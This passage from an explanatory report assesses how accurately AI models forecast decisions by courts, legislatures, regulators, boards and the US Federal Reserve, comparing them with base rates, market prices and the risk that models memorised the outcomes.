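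Aletras and colleagues used judgments because they couldn't get the applications, and they warned that the Court might have tailored its account of the facts to the outcome. They thought the risk was limited because the Court usually takes its facts from national courts and the parties seldom dispute them. This is a fair defence, but it rests on an assumption they couldn't test.

### Identifying, categorising and forecasting

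*Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions* (Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols, 2022) separates three tasks that researchers had all called prediction. Identifying an outcome means finding it in a judgment that states it, which helps someone count the results of thousands of cases. Categorising means sorting judgments by outcome using the rest of their text, as Aletras did. Forecasting means predicting the outcome from information that existed before the decision.

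Programs have categorised decisions of the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, by outcome with almost 99% accuracy. Zambrano (2025), in *The Judge Variable*, suspects that they were detecting the court's drafting habits. The court typically introduces the appellant's argument with "alors selon le moyen que" when it rejects an appeal and "alors que" when it allows one. A program can easily use this difference to identify the winner without any information about the dispute.

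*Legal Judgment Prediction* (Medvedeva and McBride, 2023) reviewed 171 papers from the previous ten years that claimed to predict court decisions. Only 12 used information that was available before the decision. Those 12, which include several studies of the US Supreme Court, reported accuracy between 56% and 79%.

*Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues, 2021) measured how much the choice of documents affects predictions. When the Strasbourg court asks a government to respond to an application, it publishes its questions and a summary of the applicant's account, often years before the judgment. The researchers trained three kinds of model on these summaries, and the same three kinds on the facts sections of the judgments in the same cases. They tested each model on cases from the year after its training data ended.

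| Test year | Always "violation" | Best forecast, from the early summary | Best score, from the judgment's facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 60% | 68% | 87% |
| 2019 | 58% | 67% | 92% |
| 2020 | 67% | 65% | 62% |

In 2018 and 2019 the forecasts beat the base rate by eight or nine percentage points, about the same lead that the best Supreme Court model had over always guessing "reverse". In 2020 they did slightly worse than the base rate. Scores based on the judgments also fell sharply that year, and the researchers couldn't find out why. The base rate is a slightly unfair comparison, because the researchers trained the models on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so the models couldn't learn that violations were more common.

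The gap between the last two columns has more than one possible cause. Medvedeva and colleagues think the ruling affects how the Court words the facts. But the early summary also gives only the applicant's side, while the judgment takes account of the government's reply, and the experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Length doesn't explain the gap, since shortening the judgments' facts to match the summaries barely changed the simplest model's score. If the missing reply explains much of it, a forecast made just before the ruling, using both sides' arguments, could score well above 67%.

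These forecasts also start late in the process. The Court sends only about 15–20% of applications to governments. In 2020 it dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible, while its judgments covered 1,901. Without any model, a forecast that a future application will fail would be right at least 95% of the time.

The models in the 2021 study are small by current standards, and a new language model would probably predict more accurately from the same summaries. But old cases are a poor test of this, because a language model may recall the result even if the researchers give it only the early summary. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested language models on 30 of the Court's free-expression cases, again using the facts from the judgments. Early experiments showed that the models had memorised cases, especially famous ones.

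### Trial and appeal courts

The other true forecasts that Medvedeva and McBride found had similar results. In the United States, two models used only one side's account of the case. The one based on plaintiffs' claims was right 67% of the time, and the one based on complaints, the documents that open a lawsuit, was right 61% of the time. The highest figure, 79%, came from a study of asylum claims that also used data on the weather and the news.

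Two studies used the lower court's decision to predict the outcome of an appeal. The one on German tax cases had an F1 score of 0.57. F1 combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of real positives it finds, and a perfect score is 1. The other, on Brazilian federal courts, scored 0.37 on a correlation scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The Brazilian researchers still reported that their model beat human experts, so the low score may be due more to the difficulty of the task than to the model.

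China accounts for 78 of the 171 papers, by far the most of any country, partly because its courts have published millions of judgments. Nearly all of this work is categorisation. The standard dataset contains 2.6 million criminal cases, with the facts taken from the judgments. Models trained on parts of it have named the right charge up to 98% of the time, but even with the court's own account of the crime, they have got the prison term right only 38–65% of the time.

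A newer approach simulates the trial. *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play the judge, plaintiff and defendant in 100 Chinese civil cases, from the opening of the hearing to the judgment. Another model scored each simulated judgment against the real one. Simulating the trial raised the overall score by only 2–7% compared with asking a model for a judgment straight from the facts. This isn't a forecast either, because the inputs included facts that the real court had established.

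### Which disputes reach a judge

Lower courts decide far more cases than a supreme court, which gives a model more to learn from, and the law in most of those cases is clearer. Both differences might make lower courts easier to predict, but Priest and Klein's selection argument applies here too. Parties tend to settle disputes with an obvious winner, which removes many of the cases that would be easiest to predict.

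Suppose a builder sues a customer for €100,000, and a trial would cost each side €15,000. If both think the builder has a 90% chance of winning, the builder expects to come away from a trial with €75,000 and the customer expects to lose €105,000. Any settlement between those sums leaves both better off. If p is the builder's estimate of the chance that the builder wins, and q is the customer's estimate of the same chance, a trial makes sense only when

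(p − q) × amount at stake > total cost of the trial

Here the dispute reaches a judge only if the builder is more optimistic than the customer by over 30 percentage points. Disagreements that large are rare in one-sided disputes and more common in close ones, so judges mostly see close disputes.

In its simplest form, the argument implies that plaintiffs should win about half of the cases that go to trial, whatever the law says. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (2026) gives outcomes for 102,721 civil cases filed in 12 US states between 1996 and 2022. About 34% settled, the plaintiff lost 44% and the plaintiff won 22%, so plaintiffs won only a third of the cases that didn't settle. This doesn't refute Priest and Klein, because the losses include cases that courts dismissed on procedural grounds, and because the 50% figure depends on both sides having the same amount at stake.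 But always predicting that the plaintiff loses would be right in about 67% of the unsettled cases, so a model has to beat 67%, rather than 50%, to be useful in predicting who wins them.

Selection also means that the disputes a model is trained on differ from those it is used to predict. A model trained only on judgments has no data on disputes that settled, but a client who asks for advice early on doesn't know whether theirs will settle. If good forecasts led more parties to settle, the cases left for the courts would be harder to predict, so measured accuracy could fall even as the forecasts became more useful.

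Appeals add another round of selection because the losing side chooses whether to continue. Aletras and colleagues raise this point about Strasbourg, where every case has already been through the national courts. The cases that reach judgment there may be those where the legal rules are unclear, which might explain why their model learned more from the facts than from the legal arguments.

Forecasters also have less information about cases in lower courts. Many courts publish only some of their decisions, and the parties' filings are often closed to the public or available only for a fee. The facts are usually in dispute. Each side revises its story in response to the other's, and witnesses may change their accounts at the hearing. Forecasting a trial court's decision therefore requires predicting whom the judge will believe, whereas other judges have usually settled what happened by the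 time a case reaches a supreme court.

### Does it help to know the judge?

One advantage of studying lower courts is that a single judge may decide hundreds of similar cases. Zambrano used this to test whether a model of one judge predicts decisions better than a model that ignores who is judging. The study covers French appeals about where children should live after their parents separate. French law lists factors the judge may consider, such as the child's wishes or violence between the parents, but doesn't rank them, so judges have a lot of discretion.

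A language model extracted the facts and outcomes from 10,306 decisions covering 18,937 children. About 67% of the children went to live mainly with their mother, 22% with their father, and 10% with both. Zambrano replaced the judges' names with pseudonyms to comply with French limits on profiling judges, and selected the 13 presiding judges with more than 300 rulings each. Zambrano then trained a specialist model for each of the 13, using only that judge's rulings, and a generalist model on 11,975 rulings by all the other judges, and repeated the whole exercise with three standard machine-learning methods.

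The abstract compares the best specialist's F1 score of 92.85 out of 100 with the generalist's 82.63, but the two models were tested on different cases. The specialist was tested on 63 rulings by one judge, and the generalist on 2,376 rulings by many other judges. The study also tests both kinds of model on the same judge's rulings, which is a much better comparison. The specialist scored higher in 31 of these 39 comparisons, with an average lead of between three and six points, depending on the method. For the judge behind the 92.85 score, the generalist scored higher in one of the three comparisons.

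Even that lead may be too large. The study counts each child as a separate ruling, and siblings usually have similar facts and the same result. If some siblings were in the training data and others in the test data, the specialist had an unfair advantage, because the generalist was not trained on any of that judge's families. Most of the 13 judges also sat in a single city, so a specialist may partly have learned local habits. The results support a modest benefit from knowing the judge. Without that information, the best generalist still predicted 87.5% of rulings correctly, compared with 68% for always predicting "mother".

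The facts came from the judgments, so this is not a true forecast. It is closer to one than most of the studies above, because the inputs that mattered most were what each parent had asked for and what the child wanted, which a lawyer would know before the ruling. Without those inputs, the F1 score of one version of the generalist fell from 79 to 61. Removing the information on abuse, neglect and similar problems made almost no difference. Some of the accuracy must also come from a rule of French procedure that judges can't go beyond what the parties request, which makes the outcome easy to guess when only one parent asks for the child.

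Zambrano cites a 2020 study in which a model given only the surnames of the Strasbourg judges predicted 65% of cases correctly. That accuracy may reflect which country was being challenged rather than how particular judges decide. The judge elected for that country always sits on the main panels, so the surnames can indicate the country, and some countries lose much more often than others.

The differences between judges look larger in asylum cases. Zambrano describes a 2025 study by Claire Barale, Michael Rovatsos and Nehal Bhuta, whose models relied more on the judge's identity and the date of the hearing than on the legal reasons for the claim. When the researchers limited the data to three judges who granted asylum very often and three who rarely or never did, the models' F1 score rose from 89.8 to 93.8. Minors and LGBT applicants did much better before the generous judges, but their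 cases went disproportionately to the strict ones. An applicant can use such a forecast only after learning who the judge will be, which may be too late to change the claim.

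## How well can AI predict legislatures, regulators and company boards?

AI systems can predict about 90% of individual votes in the US Congress, but most of that accuracy probably comes from knowing each member's party. They do worse on abstentions, on members who break with their party, and on whether a bill will become law. Regulators and company boards are harder to study, because outsiders often can't see the evidence these bodies considered or the options they turned down.

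Legislatures produce plenty of data. The Supreme Court decides 50 to 60 argued cases a term, whereas the US Senate held more than 600 recorded votes in 2025. Members also serve for years, vote repeatedly on similar bills, and have party leaders who tell them how to vote.

### Placing members and bills on a line

Political scientists usually start with an ideal point model, which places every member on a left–right line. A member's ideal point is the position of the bill that the member would like best. In its standard form, the model gives the probability that a member votes for a bill as

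P(yea) = σ(x × a + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)

Here x is the member's position, a measures how sharply the bill divides the two ends of the line, and b measures how popular the bill is overall. The function σ turns any number into a probability. For an invented bill with a = 2 and b = 1, a member on the right (x = 1) has a 95% chance of voting yes, a member in the middle (x = 0) has 73%, and a member on the left (x = −1) has 27%. For a bill that renames a post office, a would be close to zero and b would be high, so nearly everyone would vote yes.

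A program estimates all these numbers together from past votes. Members who often vote the same way end up close to each other, and the line separates Democrats from Republicans even if the program has no data on party. But the program needs votes on a bill to work out that bill's a and b, so it can estimate how an absent member would have voted but can't forecast the vote on a new bill.

Gerrish and Blei (2011), in *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text*, avoided this problem by estimating a and b from the bill's words. One of their models grouped words that tend to appear together into topics, then learned how each topic related to a and b. A simpler model linked phrases directly to a and b. The data covered 1.8 million votes in Congress from 1997 to the start of 2011.

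Always guessing "yes" would have predicted 85% of the votes correctly. The topic model got 89% right and the simpler model 90%. In those tests, the researchers hid a random sixth of the bills from each two-year Congress, so the models had often trained on votes that came after the ones they predicted. In a stricter test, the models trained only on the earlier months of a Congress and predicted votes in the next three months. They got 87% and 88% right, only slightly better than the 85% from always guessing "yes" on the full data.

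Models that place each member on a single left-right line predict some members' votes poorly. *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model* (2012) gives the examples of Ron Paul, a Texas Republican, and Dennis Kucinich, an Ohio Democrat. The standard model repeatedly got their votes wrong because their opinions, though consistent, didn't fit that line. De Marchi, Dorsey and Ensley (2020) found in *Policy and the structure of roll call voting in the US house* that a bill's topic and committee helped to predict votes on final passage, while members' ideology added little.

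### What happens in a new Congress

A bill's topic is less useful for predicting votes after an election changes which party is in charge. About three-quarters of the bills that reach a vote have a sponsor from the party in power. If a model is trained while Democrats run the House, most of the health bills in its training data will be Democratic, and it may learn that Democrats vote for health bills. Its predictions will then be wrong when Republicans take over and introduce their own health bills.

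*Party Matters* (Kornilova, Argyle and Eidelman, 2018) excluded near-unanimous votes, trained models to predict congressional votes using data from 2005–2012, and tested them on held-out bills from those years and on the next two Congresses. Some models used a summary of the bill, some used only the share of its sponsors from each party, and some used both.

| Input | 2005–2012 | 2013–2014 | 2015–2016 |
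|---|---|---|---|
| None (always "yes") | 68% | 66% | 61% |
| Bill summary | 83% | 77% | 70% |
| Sponsors' parties | 81% | 82% | 67% |
| Both | 86% | 84% | 71% |

In 2013–2014, the sponsors' parties predicted votes better than the summary did, and adding the summary improved the score by only about one point. Accuracy fell sharply in 2015–2016, even for the models that used both party and summary. House Republicans had split, which made party a weaker guide to votes, and the conservative Freedom Caucus helped force out the party's own Speaker, John Boehner.

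### Asking a language model to play the politician

Persona simulation means prompting a language model to reason and vote as a named decision-maker. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (Kreutner, Lutz and Strohmaier, 2025) tested this on 47 important votes from 2024, covering 27,770 individual decisions by 710 members. The prompt gave the model a member's name, age, gender, birthplace, country, national party and European group, which is an alliance of national parties. It also included the speeches that each group's representative made before the vote, with names and parties removed. The model reasoned in writing and then answered "for", "against" or "abstention".

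A 70-billion-parameter Llama model whose training data ended before the first of these votes had the best result, a weighted F1 score of 0.793. The weighted version of F1, the measure used in the German tax study, scores each of the three answers separately, then averages the scores, giving more weight to more common answers.

A model can score fairly well on this average by getting only the most common answer right. About 77% of the votes were "for". Always guessing "for" would find every one of them and be right 77% of the time, which gives an F1 of 0.87 for that answer and zero for the other two. The weighted average is 0.77 × 0.87, or about 0.67. Simulating hundreds of politicians scored 0.79, compared with 0.67 for always guessing "for".

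Most of the improvement from using a persona comes from the member's party. In a test on a smaller Llama model, the member's name alone scored 0.681. Adding the national party raised the score to 0.722, and adding every other detail raised it only to 0.728. In a test of the large model without reasoning, Kreutner and colleagues replaced every debate speech with one that argued the opposite, and the score fell only from 0.772 to 0.753. The predicted votes changed most for members on the far left and far right, and hardly changed for centrists, whose views are closer to the model's default answers.

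*Political Actor Agent* (Li, Gong and Jiang, 2024) describes a more elaborate simulation of the US House of Representatives. Each of 432 members got a profile with personal details, facts about the district, bills they had sponsored and 20 of their past votes. For each bill, the language model considered what the member thought best, what voters in the district wanted and what the party's leaders wanted. The program first predicted the votes of party leaders, the relevant committee chair and groups with an interest in the bill, then showed these predictions to the other simulated members.

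Using GPT-4o-mini, the system predicted 91.8% of votes correctly when its profiles drew on only the earliest fifth of the data, compared with 86.5% for the best older method. When both could use the earliest 60%, the system scored 92.1% and the older method 91.7%. The system's main advantage is that it needs few past votes, which helps in predicting how newly elected members will vote.

Some leakage is possible, because the votes date from 2021 onwards and the profiles drew on Wikipedia pages as they stood in March 2024, which may describe how a member voted on a famous bill. Li and colleagues tested whether the model was relying on its memory of particular politicians. Replacing names and bill numbers with random numbers lowered accuracy by only one point, and swapping the names of members with opposing views lowered it by less than two. These results suggest that the model relied little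 on names, but they don't rule out leakage from later facts in the profiles, or from bills that the model could recognise from their content.

How well the method works also seems to depend heavily on the model and the data. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs in Predictive Political QA with Semi-Structured Data*, tested it with three much smaller language models on a different set of congressional votes. Its macro-F1, which gives each possible answer equal weight however rare it is, was between 42 and 44 out of 100, roughly what random guessing would score on a yes-or-no question. Li and colleagues had reported 92 on the same kind of scale. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also tested their own method, which adds data on which politicians tend to vote together, and it reached 56 at best.

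### How much is left after party?

Li and colleagues used five methods for comparison, but none was a simple party-line rule, the obvious baseline. Roll Call's *Vote studies* (2026) gives an idea of how well that rule would do. In 2025, a majority of one party opposed a majority of the other on 85.3% of recorded votes in Congress, the highest share since the count began in 1953. On those votes, the average member sided with their party between 92% and 96% of the time, depending on the party and chamber. Anyone who knew each party's position could have matched the simulation's score on those votes without a language model.

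This comparison is rough. It covers a different year, when the Senate held an unusual number of party-line votes on presidential nominations. It also assumes that the forecaster knows each party's position in advance, though leaders usually announce it. The tests that removed parts of the simulation also suggest that its accuracy depends on party. Accuracy fell by 11 points without the leaders' votes and by nine without personal details, which include party membership, but by only one without the facts about the district.

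As with the licensing board, a few wrongly predicted votes can change the outcome. Suppose the majority party has 220 seats and the minority 215, and a forecaster predicts that a bill will pass on a straight party-line vote. If three members of the majority vote against their party, the bill fails 217 to 218, even though the forecaster predicted 99.3% of the votes correctly.

A forecaster can name the likely rebels but has a harder time predicting when they will rebel. Henry Cuellar, a Texas Democrat, opposed his party on 35.9% of these votes in 2025, more than anyone else in the House. Brian Fitzpatrick had the highest rate among House Republicans, at 18.9%. A forecast that Cuellar would rebel every time would have been wrong on almost two votes in three.

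Legislators may rebel for reasons that have nothing to do with the bill. In April 2025, a small group of Republicans wanted new parents in the House to be able to vote by proxy. Their leaders tried to block this with a clause in a resolution, or rule, whose main purpose was to open debate on a voter ID bill. The group joined the Democrats to defeat the resolution, although the House later returned to the bill. Nothing in the bill's text would have helped a model predict the defeat. Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, complained that about 20 colleagues "take down the rules of bills they like, just to prove another point".

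Results from other countries also suggest that the errors cluster by party. *Framework of Voting Prediction of Parliament Members* (Mizrahi, Berkovitz and colleagues, 2025) trained models on older votes from Canada, Israel, Tunisia, the United Kingdom and the United States, and tested them on newer ones. Precision on individual votes, the share of predictions that were right, was 78–85%. For whole bills, the models predicted the majority's vote correctly 82–84% of the time. If errors on individual members were independent, they would mostly cancel out in a large parliament, and forecasts for whole bills would be almost perfect. Close votes may explain part of the shortfall. The rest probably comes from misjudging how a whole party will vote, which makes dozens of predictions wrong at once.

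Lalisse (2022), in *Measuring the Impact of Campaign Finance on Congressional Voting*, predicted votes in Congress with more than 90% accuracy from the bill's text and data on who had funded each member's campaigns. The donor data improved the forecasts even after accounting for party. This doesn't mean the money changed any votes, because donors may give to politicians who already agree with them.

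Abstentions are also hard to predict. They made up about 6% of the votes in the European study, and the best model almost never predicted one. The Qwen models, from China, predicted more of them, but only about one in eight of the best Qwen model's predicted abstentions was correct, and it missed over 90% of the real ones. Kreutner and colleagues suggest that abstaining is often strategic. A member whose national party disagrees with their European group may abstain to avoid offending either, since the group controls influence in the Parliament and the national party chooses the candidates at the next election. Opposition parties are also freer to abstain than parties that have to hold a majority together. Abstentions can decide the result, because most measures need only a majority of the votes cast. A bill that would lose 300 to 310 passes if 20 of its opponents abstain.

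### Bills that never get a vote

Most bills fail without a vote. Members of Congress introduce close to 20,000 every two years, and only a small fraction reach the floor. To estimate the chance that a bill becomes law, the anonymous forecasting site 535.fyi, in *Track record* (2026), multiplies three probabilities:

P(law) = P(gets a vote) × P(passes if voted on) × P(survives the other chamber and the president)

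If the probabilities are, for illustration, 5%, 90% and 50%, a bill has about a 2% chance of success. Even knowing for certain that members would vote for it would raise that estimate only slightly, because the main obstacle is getting a vote.

The site's own tests on five past Congresses suggest that it is much harder to predict whether a bill will become law than to predict individual votes. The site measures skill as the share of a base-rate forecaster's Brier score that its model removes. Its skill was between 0.66 and 0.76 for individual votes, but only between 0.09 and 0.13 for whether a bill became law. By the same measure, the best Supreme Court model's skill on justices' votes was about 0.25. An unnamed developer ran the site's tests, and when the site published the results in June 2026, none of its live forecasts had come due.

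Party leaders decide which bills get a vote, and they prefer to hold votes they expect to win. In 2025, Senate Republicans won 94% of the party-line votes, and House Republicans won more than 90%. Legislative votes look easy to predict because leaders have already dropped or delayed the bills they expected to fail. The reverse happens in civil courts, where the parties settle the obvious cases and leave the judge with the close ones.

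Language models can also predict the official reasons for a bill, at least a routine one. Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, gave six models the changes proposed in 15 Romanian bills and asked them to write the explanatory memorandum for each. Another model scored how closely each memorandum matched the real one, and the best three models averaged more than 4.6 out of 5. They did well on standard bills, such as those bringing an EU directive into national law, but when a bill had an unusual political background, they made up reasons that were plausible but baseless. A company that relied on such a memorandum might prepare for the wrong arguments.

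### Regulators

Where a proposal comes from can help predict whether it will succeed. In *GPS-Bench*, Le, Bui and colleagues (2026) collected 1,233 laws, bills, agency rules and other measures on AI policy from many jurisdictions. One of their tests asks language models whether a measure from 2024 or later succeeded. They score it by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the model gets right, so a model gains nothing by always giving the same answer. But outcomes in the collection also depend on the jurisdiction. If most failures come from a few places, a model can score well by learning which places those are, so Le and colleagues compare the scores with baselines that take jurisdiction into account.

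Forecasts about a single agency have a different problem, because a model can score well using the quality of the applications without capturing anything about the agency. The waste-plant board in the earlier example licensed 90% of sound plants and 30% of weak ones, and half the applicants were sound. A model that used engineering reports to tell them apart, and predicted "grant" for sound plants and "refuse" for weak ones, would be right 80% of the time, compared with 60% for always guessing "grant". Suppose a new chair takes over, and the board licenses only half the sound plants and none of the weak ones. Always guessing "refuse" would now be right 75% of the time, and the model would do no better, even though its accuracy would have dropped by only five percentage points.

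Drug approval mixes the same two questions. Early in a drug's development, a forecast of approval is mostly a forecast of whether the drug will work in its remaining trials, because companies rarely seek approval for a drug that has failed its trials. Once the company applies, the trial results are available, and the uncertainty is more about how the regulator will weigh the benefits against the side effects. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration sometimes asks a committee of outside experts to vote on a drug in public. The agency doesn't have to follow that vote but usually does. A model that forecasts the decision after the committee meets should therefore have to beat the simple assumption that the agency will follow the committee.

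A patent model can assess the application itself by searching older documents for the same idea, or it can predict the examiner's decision from their past grant rate. Patent records can also reveal the outcome, much as the Strasbourg judgments did. Applicants often narrow their claims after an examiner objects, so the text of a granted patent reflects those objections. A fair test has to use the text that the applicant first filed.

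Competition authorities clear the great majority of the mergers that companies report to them. A model that always predicted "cleared" would be very accurate, but it wouldn't help the few companies that have reason to worry. Lawyers also talk clients out of deals that an authority would obviously block, so those deals never appear in the data.

Securities regulators' records show which companies they charged with fraud, but not which ones committed fraud without being caught. A model trained on these records therefore predicts which companies get caught. If the regulator concentrates on one industry, the model will rate companies in that industry as riskier even if fraud is just as common elsewhere. Those ratings are useful to a company that wants to know whether it will face charges, but they could badly mislead an investor trying to judge whether the company is honest.

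### Company boards and shareholders

Company boards give a model much less to learn from. Directors meet in private, and their minutes usually stay private unless a lawsuit reveals them. They tend to settle disagreements before the formal vote, so the record contains few dissents, and without dissents a model can't use votes to place directors on a line as it can with members of Congress. The public also rarely learns what a board considered and rejected. If a board discusses firing its chief executive at four meetings and does it at the fifth, outsiders see one decision instead of five. A researcher could count every quarter in which the chief executive stays as a decision not to fire, but that would treat a board that came within one vote of firing the same as one that never discussed it.

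Shareholder votes are closer to legislative ones. Listed companies publish vote totals, US mutual funds have to disclose how they voted, and advisory firms issue voting recommendations to investors before the meeting. A forecaster could use all of this to predict each large fund's vote and add up the shares. Most management proposals pass easily, though, so always guessing "pass" is a strong baseline. Managers can also count likely votes in advance and withdraw a proposal that seems likely to fail, or make a deal with the investors behind a hostile one. A fair test would look at contested votes, such as board elections with rival candidates, and use only information that was public before the meeting.

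## How well can AI predict interest-rate decisions?

AI systems can usually predict whether the US central bank, the Federal Reserve (the Fed), will raise, cut or hold its main interest rate. The most thoroughly tested system got 91% of these decisions right. But market prices already predict rate decisions well. When the Financial Times compared an AI system with market prices, the system was only as accurate as the prices, and it relied mainly on them.

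The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) sets the US central bank's interest rate. Its twelve voting members are seven governors and five presidents of regional Reserve Banks (Takano, Hirano and Nakagawa, 2025, *Modeling Hawkish-Dovish Latent Beliefs in Multi-Agent Debate-Based LLMs*). They meet eight times a year and publish a statement explaining each decision. Two weeks before each meeting, the Federal Reserve publishes the Beige Book, a summary of what businesses around the country are saying about the economy.

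The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets interest rates for the Fed, leaves a much better record than a company board does. It makes a decision at every meeting, so the data include the times it chose not to change the rate. Members give speeches between meetings, which lets researchers sort them into hawks, who favour higher rates to control inflation, and doves, who favour lower rates to support jobs. The outcome is also a number, so researchers can measure how far off a forecast was. Economists measure rate changes in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, and the Fed usually changes the rate by 25 or leaves it alone.

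The Fed has also tried to be predictable. *Fed Communication and Market Attention* (Milo, 2026) uses more than 300,000 reports by professional forecasters to show that the Fed's communications improve forecasts of its next moves but worsen forecasts of the economy. Kevin Warsh, who took over as chair in 2026, has cut back on these communications. The Fed may also drop its "dot plot", a chart of where officials expect rates to go, according to *The Fed's forecasts keep missing, so it may stop making them* (Hoffman, 2026). Models that did well when the Fed communicated more may now do worse.

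### Simulating a meeting

Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) simulated the whole committee in *FOMC In Silico*. They gave a language model the persona of each real member, as in the simulation of the European Parliament, but their simulated members also discuss the decision before they vote. Each one runs on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose training data end in October 2023.

For each meeting, the program first collects the information available at the time, including figures for inflation, jobs, growth and financial markets, as well as the Fed's last statement, recent news and members' speeches. It also writes its own updated version of the Beige Book. It then builds a persona for each member from their career, past views and recent remarks. The persona for Warsh describes an inflation hawk who nevertheless thinks current conditions justify lower rates.

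Each simulated member privately recommends a rate and gives a confidence level, c. The program converts this into a measure of uncertainty, in basis points:

σ = 25 × (1 − c)/c

A member who is 50% confident has an uncertainty of 25 basis points, and one who is 85% confident has an uncertainty of about 4. When a member hears a colleague argue for a different rate, the program applies the standard statistical rule for combining two uncertain estimates:

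change in view = σ²/(σ² + τ²) × (colleague's rate − member's rate)

Here τ measures how unreliable the colleague's argument is. Suppose τ is 25 and the colleague wants a rate 25 basis points higher. The member who is 50% confident moves 12.5 basis points towards the colleague, while the one who is 85% confident moves less than one basis point.

The simulated chair opens the meeting by describing the main dilemma, such as high inflation alongside a weakening job market, without revealing a preferred rate. In the first round, members discuss the economy but don't name a rate. Junior members speak first so that senior ones don't sway them. The chair sums up, and in the second round each member says which rate they now favour. The chair then proposes a single rate and can revise it if enough members signal they are unhappy.

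Finally, the members vote on the chair's proposal. They dissent only if they disagree strongly enough, and Kazinnik and Sinclair set that threshold so that simulated members would dissent about as often as real ones, in roughly 4–8% of votes. If fewer than half dissent, the proposal becomes the new rate. Otherwise, the committee adopts the median of the members' preferred rates.

### How accurate was it?

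Kazinnik and Sinclair ran the simulation on all 218 meetings from February 2000 to June 2026, including emergency ones, and compared it with three other methods. The first always predicts no change. The second is a Taylor rule, a formula that sets the rate from inflation and the state of the economy. The third uses a mathematical model of voting to combine the simulated members' private opinions, with no discussion.

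| Forecaster | Average error, all meetings (basis points) | Hike, cut or hold correct | Average error when the Fed moved | Direction correct when the Fed moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated committee | 8.3 | 91% | 12.8 | 92% |
| Same opinions, no discussion | 7.5 | 93% | 13.6 | 91% |
| No change | 12.6 | 66% | 37.0 | 0% |
| Taylor rule | 39.6 | 28% | 35.0 | 66% |

The simulation correctly identified 39 of 40 hikes, 29 of 34 cuts and 130 of 144 holds. That is far better than always guessing "hold", which would have missed all 74 changes. Another headline figure, that the simulated rate was within 25 basis points of the real one at 94.5% of meetings, is less impressive. A forecast of no change would have been that close at 88% of meetings, because the Fed rarely moves the rate by more than 25 basis points.

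Some of the decisions were also easy to predict. From 2010 to late 2015 the Fed kept its rate near zero at all 47 meetings, and the simulation predicted a hold every time. Without those meetings, its accuracy falls to 88%, compared with 57% for always guessing "hold".

The simulation's largest errors came when the Fed made unusually big moves. In 2022, as inflation surged, the Fed raised the rate by 75 basis points at four meetings in a row, but the simulation's predicted rates imply rises of only 23 to 38 basis points. In September 2024 the Fed cut the rate by 50 basis points. Kazinnik and Sinclair describe the simulation's forecast for that meeting as a quarter-point cut, but the rate they list, 5.33%, is less than five basis points below the existing one, which counts as a hold by their definition.

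Discussion in the simulated meeting didn't make the forecasts more accurate. Combining the private opinions mathematically worked about as well, and so did leaving out the meeting, which gave an average error of 8.0. Discussion mainly increased agreement, since removing either the chair's opening or the round on the economy raised dissent by about 40%.

This finding changed between drafts. *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, by European Central Bank economist Holm-Hadulla (2026), comments on a March version that covered 215 meetings and had an average error of 9.1 basis points. In that version, the simulated committee's error was 29% lower than the mathematical vote's. By July, the mathematical vote was slightly more accurate.

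Holm-Hadulla also noted that accuracy was "much lower" in an unconditional test. In the main test, Kazinnik and Sinclair reset the simulation to the Fed's actual rate and last statement before each meeting, so a mistake at one meeting couldn't carry over to the next. That is fair for predicting the next decision, because a real forecaster knows the current rate. But a company borrowing for two years needs to know where rates will be after a dozen or more meetings, and the 8.3-basis-point result is weak evidence of how well the simulation would predict that.

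### The missing comparison with the market

Kazinnik and Sinclair didn't compare the backtest with futures prices, which are the obvious baseline. Traders buy and sell contracts whose value depends on the average federal funds rate in a given month, so the prices reveal what they expect the Fed to do. Suppose the rate is 3.63% and futures imply an average expectation of 3.43% after the next meeting. If the only realistic choices are a hold and a quarter-point cut, the implied chance of a cut is

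(3.63 − 3.43)/0.25 = 80%

Anyone can make this calculation without a language model. Prediction markets, where people bet directly on the decision, also have a strong record. *Kalshi maintains a 'perfect forecast record' in predicting Fed rate decisions* (Angelo, 2026) reports on a study in which the prediction market Kalshi beat professional forecasters. Kalshi opened only in 2021, so its record covers far fewer than 218 meetings, but 91% accuracy doesn't look exceptional next to that record.

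Some of the market's opinion may still reach the simulated members, because their data include the yield on two-year US government bonds, which tends to fall when investors expect rate cuts. The simulation's accuracy may therefore reflect traders' expectations as well as its own analysis of the economy.

Kazinnik and Sinclair have since started a fairer test. From July 2026, they save a forecast five to seven days before each meeting, along with the odds on Kalshi and another prediction market, Polymarket. In earlier live forecasts, made in April 2026, they predicted a cut for that month's meeting and a hike for June, but the Fed held rates both times. A corrected version of the simulation predicts both holds, but they ran it after the decisions. The new test covers only four meetings in 2026, so it will take years to show whether the simulation can beat the market.

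### Was the model remembering?

GPT-4o was trained on a great deal of text about past Fed decisions. When Kazinnik and Sinclair asked it to recall the rate changes without giving it any economic data, it was right for 97% of the meetings. They argue that the simulation nevertheless didn't rely on this memory. The average error was 8.2 basis points for the 196 meetings before the training cutoff and 9.1 for the 22 after it, a difference that could be due to chance. Nine of the ten largest errors were also at meetings whose outcomes the model could recall.

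The second argument is good evidence that the simulation wasn't just looking up answers, but the first is weaker because the later meetings were easier to predict. The Fed held rates at 16 of the 22, cut them by 25 basis points at five and by 50 at one. Always predicting no change would have been off by an average of 8.0 basis points at these meetings, slightly less than the simulation. Before the cutoff, the same rule would have been off by about 13, compared with 8.2 for the simulation. By this measure, the simulation beat the simplest baseline only at meetings that GPT-4o could have read about in training.

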